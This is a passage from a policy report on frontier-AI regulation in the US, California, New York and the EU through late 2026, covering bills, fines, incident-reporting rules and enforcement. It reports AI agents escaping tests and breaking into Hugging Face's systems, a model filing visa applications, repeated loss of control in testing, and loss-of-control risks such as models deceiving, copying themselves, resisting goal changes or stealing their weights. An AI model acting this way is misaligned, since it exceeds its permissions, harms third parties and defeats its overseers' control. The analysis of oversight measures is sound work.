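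The accord improves on the promises of 2023 in one respect. Its controls apply during training, when a model may already be able to escape from a test or speed up research, whereas the 2023 companies promised only to test before release. But Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, are missing from the 2026 list, though both are large AI companies and supply computing power to frontier developers.

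The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Signatories and officials interpreted this differently. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026) and asked Congress to put the new term into law. This could cause confusion, because a federal statute might apply the word to software as ordinary as a spam filter, while researchers who want governments to prohibit superintelligence do not mean today's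 software.

### A task force and five deadlines

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to oversee the government's work on AI. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, were to lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action followed a test in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October the task force had told laboratories to report such behaviour and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

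The incident suggests why officials want prompt reports. A false visa application is a nuisance, but the State Department cannot look for others like it until it knows that a machine sent the first. Biden's order had based its reporting requirement on a statute that carries fines and prison terms. Congress has passed no equivalent for AI incidents, so it is unclear what the task force could do to a laboratory that failed to report one, apart from putting pressure on it in other ways.

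The accord had set no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies (the White House now listed SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, in place of xAI) and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the timetable:

| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| A safety team of its own that watches over its models | End of December 2026 |
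| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A public schedule for introducing technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| A minimum standard, set by the company, for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A meeting at which independent directors check compliance (a goal only) | End of January 2027 |

These dates make it easier to notice when a company does nothing. By New Year, anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor and who it is. But the dates reveal little about quality, because a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and there is no deadline for the auditor's conclusions. Each company also writes its own internal standard, which can be low. The commitments remain voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives consumers, so a false public claim about an audit might lead to a case, but that is not a power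 to order the audit or act on its results.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress had passed no general statute on frontier models by December 2026, though it had legislated on narrower uses of AI. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, requires websites to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. By December, however, members had drafted much stronger frontier bills than those of September. The table compares three that Hashim and colleagues consider serious.

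| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | The federal government | The federal government, whose approval every covered model needs before release | The Commerce Secretary |
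| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Conditions for approval | Set by the government |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model, which no federal statute on AI yet does. The version of FRONTIER that Trahan wrote with Obernolte would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and this preemption had lost it support among Democrats and safety advocates. Trahan's revised bill drops the preemption. Obernolte has not formally joined her as a sponsor, though she says they are still talking.

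MONITOR comes closest to the kind of licensing that drug companies face. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That fairly describes the summer, when Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their releases to suit the government. In June Anthropic received a letter that the public could not read. Under a statute, however, a company that was refused would normally know which standard it had failed and could challenge the decision in court.

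Independent organisations that test AI models can hire faster than a government department, but they may depend on the developers for their income. Government evaluators avoid that conflict of interest but would need much more money than CAISI's $10 million a year, especially if they work inside every frontier company and test models before internal use, as SAFE AI proposes.

SAFE AI also deals with AI that speeds up its own development. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to build them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be fairly easy to check, but limits on capabilities would be harder to apply because a model may already have passed them by the time anyone can test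 it.

The bill would make developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties. Under that rule, Hugging Face could have sought damages from OpenAI without proving that anyone at OpenAI meant to break in.

The bill's weak point is its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost as soon as it became law, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Trump signed it on 1 March 2027, they would start in September 2028. SAFE AI is still a discussion draft, and one Republican supports it. Any bill that does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must start again in the next one, which Democrats will control. Trump could veto whatever they pass, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so supporters would need many more Republicans than they have now.

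## California's vetoed bill and the state laws that followed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made the developers of frontier models legally responsible for trying to prevent catastrophes. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, was the most direct American attempt of the period to turn the experts' warnings into law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In 2025 he signed a weaker law, SB 53, which New York then adapted.

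A California law can reach much of the AI industry. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state.

### What the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. At 2024 prices these two conditions were not far apart. Suppose a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then

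10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours ≈ $139 million

If renting a chip cost less than about $1.44 an hour, a model could pass the compute threshold and still cost too little to train for the bill to cover it. A company that further trained someone else's covered model would have been responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

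The duties concerned only "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also meant harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, which covers much of what the experts meant by loss of control. The definition included other harms of similar gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

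### One developer, from training to release

If Newsom had signed the bill, it would have applied to a model that a hypothetical company, Larkfield, planned for 2026, because training would take 2 × 10^26 operations and cost about $280 million.

Before training starts, Larkfield has to protect the model against theft, build a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol describes the tests Larkfield will run, the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and how it will deal with the risk that the model helps create another dangerous one. Larkfield publishes the protocol with its secrets removed, and the state attorney general can ask for the full version. Senior staff have to make sure everyone follows the protocol.

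In June the testers find that the model, without its safeguards, can guide untrained people through growing a virus. Larkfield trains it to refuse and tests it again, keeping records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the work. While an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remains, the law forbids releasing the model or using it inside the company for anything except training and evaluating it. So Larkfield would have to deal with the danger before its engineers could use the model to write code for its successor.

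Larkfield decides on the release itself, without an official's approval, so this is not licensing. Within 30 days, its chief technology officer or someone more senior signs a statement of compliance for the attorney general. An outside auditor checks the company every year, and Larkfield publishes the report, again leaving out the secrets.

In August some of Larkfield's AI agents break out of a test and get into another company's computers. If the incident demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm, Larkfield has 72 hours to report it. An engineer who thinks managers are hiding something may tell the attorney general or the labour commissioner, and the company may not punish her for it. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers get the same protection. The protection also covers warnings about models too small for the rest of the law to apply to.

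The attorney general can sue if Larkfield breaks these rules. If a violation causes death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine can reach 10% of the model's computing cost ($28 million), or 30% for later violations. A court can also award damages or order the company to stop. But Larkfield isn't liable merely because its model did harm. Its liability on safety depends mainly on whether it took reasonable care. That is judged partly by comparing its protocol with those of rivals with similar models, so carelessness across the industry would help its defence.

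The bill would also have required data centre operators to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off. The Future of Life Institute had asked for something similar in 2023.

### How the bill changed between February and August

Wiener introduced a stricter bill on 7 February 2024. Foley's law-firm briefing, *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes its central idea, the "positive safety determination". A developer could make one if it reasonably believed that a model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications. The test was hard to meet because nobody knew how to show that a model lacked such a capability. By August the bill only required developers to take reasonable care,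 a standard courts routinely apply in negligence cases.

The amendments also weakened enforcement. Early versions required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury and let the attorney general seek fines before anything had gone wrong. The final version dropped the criminal penalty and, for most safety violations, limited fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Legislators also dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, gave oversight instead to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models appointed by the governor and the legislature.

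Other changes responded to objections from start-ups and open-model developers. Wiener added the $100 million minimum, so that the law would not cover small companies by accident, and the $10 million minimum for further training. He also limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer still controls. Anthropic had asked for several of the August amendments, and later told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

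### Supporters, opponents and their arguments

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill and, with Stuart Russell, called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. The Center for AI Safety's political arm was one of the bill's sponsors. Elon Musk said that California should probably pass it, although it would have applied to his company, xAI. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading laboratories signed a letter supporting it, some of them against their employers' position.

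The opponents included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image database helped start the modern AI boom, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's Brain laboratory. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. So did eight of California's members of Congress, which Pho (2026) calls unusual in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's place as the industry's global centre.

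Li's main worry was open models. She thought that if developers were held responsible for what others did with their models, they would stop publishing weights, and universities and small companies would lose the models they build on. Wiener replied that nobody would have to shut down a copy outside their control, and that anyone who spent heavily on changing a model would become responsible for it. This answered only part of the objection, because a developer's tests still had to consider later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. If a model became dangerous without its refusals, the developer could perhaps have sold it as an online service, but publishing its weights would have been legally risky. The sponsors could defend this result, since nobody can recall published weights.

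Ng objected to holding developers liable. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that lawmakers should regulate the bomb, not the motor maker. The sponsors answered that the bill punished only carelessness about catastrophic harm, not every misuse, and that a careless company could already be sued under ordinary negligence law. The disagreement is partly about whether a model is more like a motor or an explosive. Society holds sellers of explosives responsible for checking their customers, and a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen is more like an explosive. A model that could not do this would have met the bill's standard fairly easily, though its developer would still have had to pay for the tests and audits.

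OpenAI argued that rules on national security should be federal. Its chief executive had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency a year earlier, so the company could claim to be consistent. Wiener agreed that a federal law would be better but saw no sign of one. He also called the bill a "commonsense measure" to write into law what large companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The companies had largely promised the tests and safety plans, which resemble the Seoul commitments of that May, but they had not promised to pay fines.

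Critics also argued that the bill's size threshold could become obsolete, catching routine work as computing grew while missing smaller models that reached dangerous capabilities more efficiently (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They were right that it could miss dangerous models. A state agency would revise the compute figure every year from 2027, but the text tied the $100 million minimum to inflation alone. If the cost of training a given model halved every year, one that cost $160 million in 2025 would cost $40 million in 2027. A newcomer could then train an equally dangerous model outside the law, and the agency could do nothing about it.

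### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The Senate vote met that threshold, but the Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed.

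Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting to its design. He took the danger seriously, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He also rejected the argument that states should not regulate AI, and said a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

One of Newsom's objections was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised ones proved as dangerous. Some might, such as models trained on DNA sequences. But that is a reason to add small models to the bill, and the veto left the large ones uncovered as well. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, also weakens his argument, because it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue.

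Newsom also wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. The bill's duties did depend on the model, not on how it was used. Larkfield would have to test its model for help with weapons even if it planned to sell the model only for writing recipes. But that approach is sensible for the dangers experts warned about, because someone who wants to make a pathogen can use an ordinary chatbot at home, which no list of high-risk settings would include. The bill also set standards only for preventing critical harm, not for basic functions such as writing recipes.

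Newsom's remaining reason was that rules should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The bill partly provided for this by requiring tests of each model, annual revisions to the protocol, and state guidance consistent with the work of the US AI Safety Institute. But it would have set the legal duties before gathering much of the evidence, and Newsom wanted the evidence first.

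The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto "a setback for responsible AI development around the world" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that advises legislators, said in ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* that she expected other states to copy the bill or try something similar.

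### The expert report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of leading experts would help the state design its rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group's leaders included Li, who had opposed the bill, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) recommended public disclosure, outside assessment of models, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents.

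*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning. Governments risk entrenching bad rules if they legislate too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait too long. Companies also hold much of the expertise and evidence. The state therefore lets them design their own precautions, requires them to disclose what they are doing, and gives officials ways to check. Cuéllar, a co-author, has since joined Anthropic.

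Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July 2025 to follow the report, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of danger from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law.

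SB 53 improves on its predecessor by expressly including in its compute total later training such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The total still doesn't include the computation a model uses when it answers.

According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the law does not prescribe particular standards for these disclosures. But a large developer must follow the framework it has written, and the state can fine it if it does not. This gives legal force to the kind of promise that companies made in Seoul, although the company still decides what to promise. It may also change the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

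*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how lobbying in 2025 weakened the law further. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) shows how late amendments narrowed the law's whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation, but an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law may have no protection.

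### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It was closer to SB 1047, and the State Senate's original text required tests for "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a rewrite taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators restored some of their provisions, and she signed the act that December on the understanding that they would amend it.

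DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law-firm briefing, describes New York's amended law, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. The law goes further than SB 53 in a few ways. Companies must report a critical incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write detailed rules, which could strengthen the law without a new vote in the legislature. Large developers pay for the office, much as drug companies help pay for the FDA.

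| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Before training, and adequate for reasonable care | Published; company sets the content | Published; company sets the content |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes, and on most internal use | No | No |
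| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees, contractors and safety advisers | Staff who handle critical risks | None in the act |
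| Largest fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

For Larkfield's $280 million model, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $28 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53. A $1 million fine would hardly matter to a company deciding whether to delay a valuable release by a month, though the publicity might.

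Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026. KPMG (2026) suggests that such laws could become a national standard in practice if enough states agree, because a company can't easily write a different safety framework for each state.

### Enforcement in 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The group could not sue under the law because only the attorney general can.

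The state said the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho. Under the law, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it kills or injures someone, and the agents had injured nobody. A model's deception of its own developer can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. SB 1047's broader definition covered a model that acted without a user's request and so increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in under that definition, and Wiener said Newsom should have chosen the original bill. New York's amended act uses California's definition, so its shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference.

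A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

In November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed earlier signs of their escape. By the state's account, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI also reportedly said it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, even a 72-hour deadline would have helped little, because the clock starts when the developer finds out.

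The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. Under those laws the state can ask a judge to order a company to change how it works, while under SB 53 the attorney general can seek only fines. If Bonta can prove his allegations, the suit may therefore do more to control OpenAI's testing than SB 53, which was written for frontier models.

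### Federal attempts to override the states

While California was still debating SB 53, Congress considered blocking state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing them. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump, acting without Congress, ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court that a law was unconstitutional or conflicted with a federal one. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later anyway. In 2026 DWT still thought that New York's and California's laws could be prime targets for a challenge.

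Preemption by statute would be more secure. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Obernolte–Trahan proposal, but Trahan later dropped the override. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators worked in September on a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models.

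For people worried about extinction, the Senate draft was better than the 2025 ban. The ban would have ended the states' rules and put nothing in their place. The draft would replace state duties with a federal power to block a model, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives anyone. That power would do more for them than the state duties, provided that officials used it. Under either plan, the states would lose the freedom to pass stronger laws.

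## The European Union's AI Act: the case where binding rules passed

By December 2026 the European Union had passed a general law on frontier models, while the British Parliament and the US Congress had not. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on the developers of the most capable models, and officials can enforce them with fines and orders. It is hard to credit the experts' warnings for the Act, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, two years before the open letters. By 2023 legislators were already negotiating the text, but they had not yet settled the rules for general-purpose models, so the warnings could still influence those.

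### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The Commission's first draft regulated AI by its use. It would have banned a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour, and set strict rules for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A model that can do thousands of tasks did not fit this scheme until somebody used it for a particular one. A legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, notes that the first draft left out general-purpose models and links their later inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI.

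Some people had noticed before ChatGPT that the 2021 draft barely covered general-purpose systems. The Future of Life Institute asked the EU in 2021 to cover them. In spring 2022 France, which was then chairing the member states' negotiations, proposed giving the developers of such systems some of the duties for high-risk AI. The member states agreed on a version of this on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but put off the details. Millions of people were soon using ChatGPT, which made further delay awkward.

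People with different views on the risk of extinction agreed that the law should cover these models. In April 2023 more than 50 researchers and organisations, including Timnit Gebru, signed a brief from the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power. They argued that developers should not be able to pass all responsibility to their customers. That month a group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) working on the Act answered the pause letter. They shared some of its concerns but disagreed with its more alarmist statements, and promised rules for very powerful AI. In June the Parliament adopted a text with duties for the developers of "foundation models".

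The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address that September, so the warnings had reached the people making the law. It is less clear whether they changed the law, because France made its proposal a year before the pause letter, and both ChatGPT and the complaints about present harms were creating pressure for the same changes.

### Lobbying and the dispute of November 2023

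OpenAI had been lobbying to limit the rules. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had sent EU officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. As OpenAI had wanted, the Parliament's text did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. In May 2023, days after asking the US Senate for a licensing agency, Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

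Other companies had plenty of access too. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations.

In November 2023, with the negotiations nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models. In a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. France and Germany each had a young AI company to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively. Mistral's shareholders included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who lobbied for the company. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should stick to product safety. Like IBM's "precision regulation",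 this approach would not have covered a dangerous model that was still inside a laboratory.

The Parliament refused to give up the rules, and the two sides compromised on 8 December after three days of talks. The duties remained binding, but the heaviest applied only to the largest models, and companies could use a code of practice to show that they complied. The Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and the member states gave final approval on 21 May, the opening day of the Seoul summit. By then Microsoft had announced an investment in Mistral, which annoyed MEPs who had listened to arguments about protecting an independent European company.

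### Duties for models with systemic risk

The Act covers any general-purpose model that a company puts on the EU market, wherever the company built it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model is general-purpose if it shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. All developers of these models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it.

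Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. This threshold is a tenth of the US reporting threshold of 2023. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier for SB 1047, training a model to the European threshold would cost about $14 million, far below the Californian bill's $100 million minimum. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold.

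A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model lacks the dangerous capabilities the law presumes. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same category. *CHAPTER V*, a guide to these articles by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lists the criteria, which include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. These criteria partly answer the complaint that compute is a crude measure of danger.

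The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) contains the main duties. A developer must:

- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including attacks on it to find its weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using it;
- record serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, without undue delay;
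- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against theft and interference.

Providers of free, open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation rules but must still meet all four of these duties. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out steps for meeting the Act's duties, including the vague requirement to "assess and reduce systemic risks". Bengio was among the independent experts who drafted it, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still meet the legal duties and show in another way that it does.

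Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the discussion of SB 1047, signs the Code and wants to sell its model in Europe. It first writes a framework for managing risk and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must examine four dangers even if it thinks them unlikely: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. For each danger, it defines levels of risk, tests the model, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or Larkfield cannot find anyone qualified. Larkfield must reduce any unacceptable risk before going ahead. When it releases the model, it sends the AI Office a report with its results and reasoning.

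The Code describes loss of control much as the experts did. It names possible sources, including models that deceive, copy themselves, resist changes to their goals, or develop better AI. Signatories' security measures must also account for the possibility that a model will steal its own weights. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of it. This rule would probably cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which California's law did not require OpenAI to report.

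Larkfield still chooses its own levels of acceptable risk, as companies did after the Seoul summit, but an official now reads its reasoning and has the legal power to reject it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no leading Chinese developer.

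### What the AI Office can do

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to monitor models in the meantime with the help of alerts from independent scientists. The plan had little effect because the Commission did not appoint the scientists until June 2026, two months before enforcement could begin. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60 members, including Bengio.

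The delay mattered when Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes the Commission pressing Anthropic for access. The Commission's spokesman could only say that the EU would ensure it got access, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion would therefore risk a fine of up to €300 million, while California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

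Developers must evaluate their models before putting them on the market, but they do not need a license or any other official approval to release them. The European Commission also says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only if those fail.

The AI Office is also small. Pisonero Hernández wrote in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Britain's AISI, by comparison, has more than 100 technical specialists.

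### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Many of the questions were about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protected their models from theft by people or AI (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

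After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who had led work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was time for the companies "to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall their models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

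Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests about the incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the main questions: every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The scientific panel helped to write the questions.

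On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. By 6 December, the Commission had used its power to demand information but had announced no formal investigation, fine, or order to restrict or withdraw a model.

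The investigations may fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the models escaped during tests. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service. A Commission official answered that the Act does not apply to the testing phase but becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both comments.

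The text of the Act gives some support to both sides. Scannell can cite the exemption. The Commission can cite Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use, a requirement that would make little sense if the law ignored everything inside the laboratory. But Article 55 binds only the providers of models that the Act already covers, and a court might decide that an unreleased model is not yet covered. The EU would then have few means under the Act of dealing with a dangerous model that a company kept for its own use.

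### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

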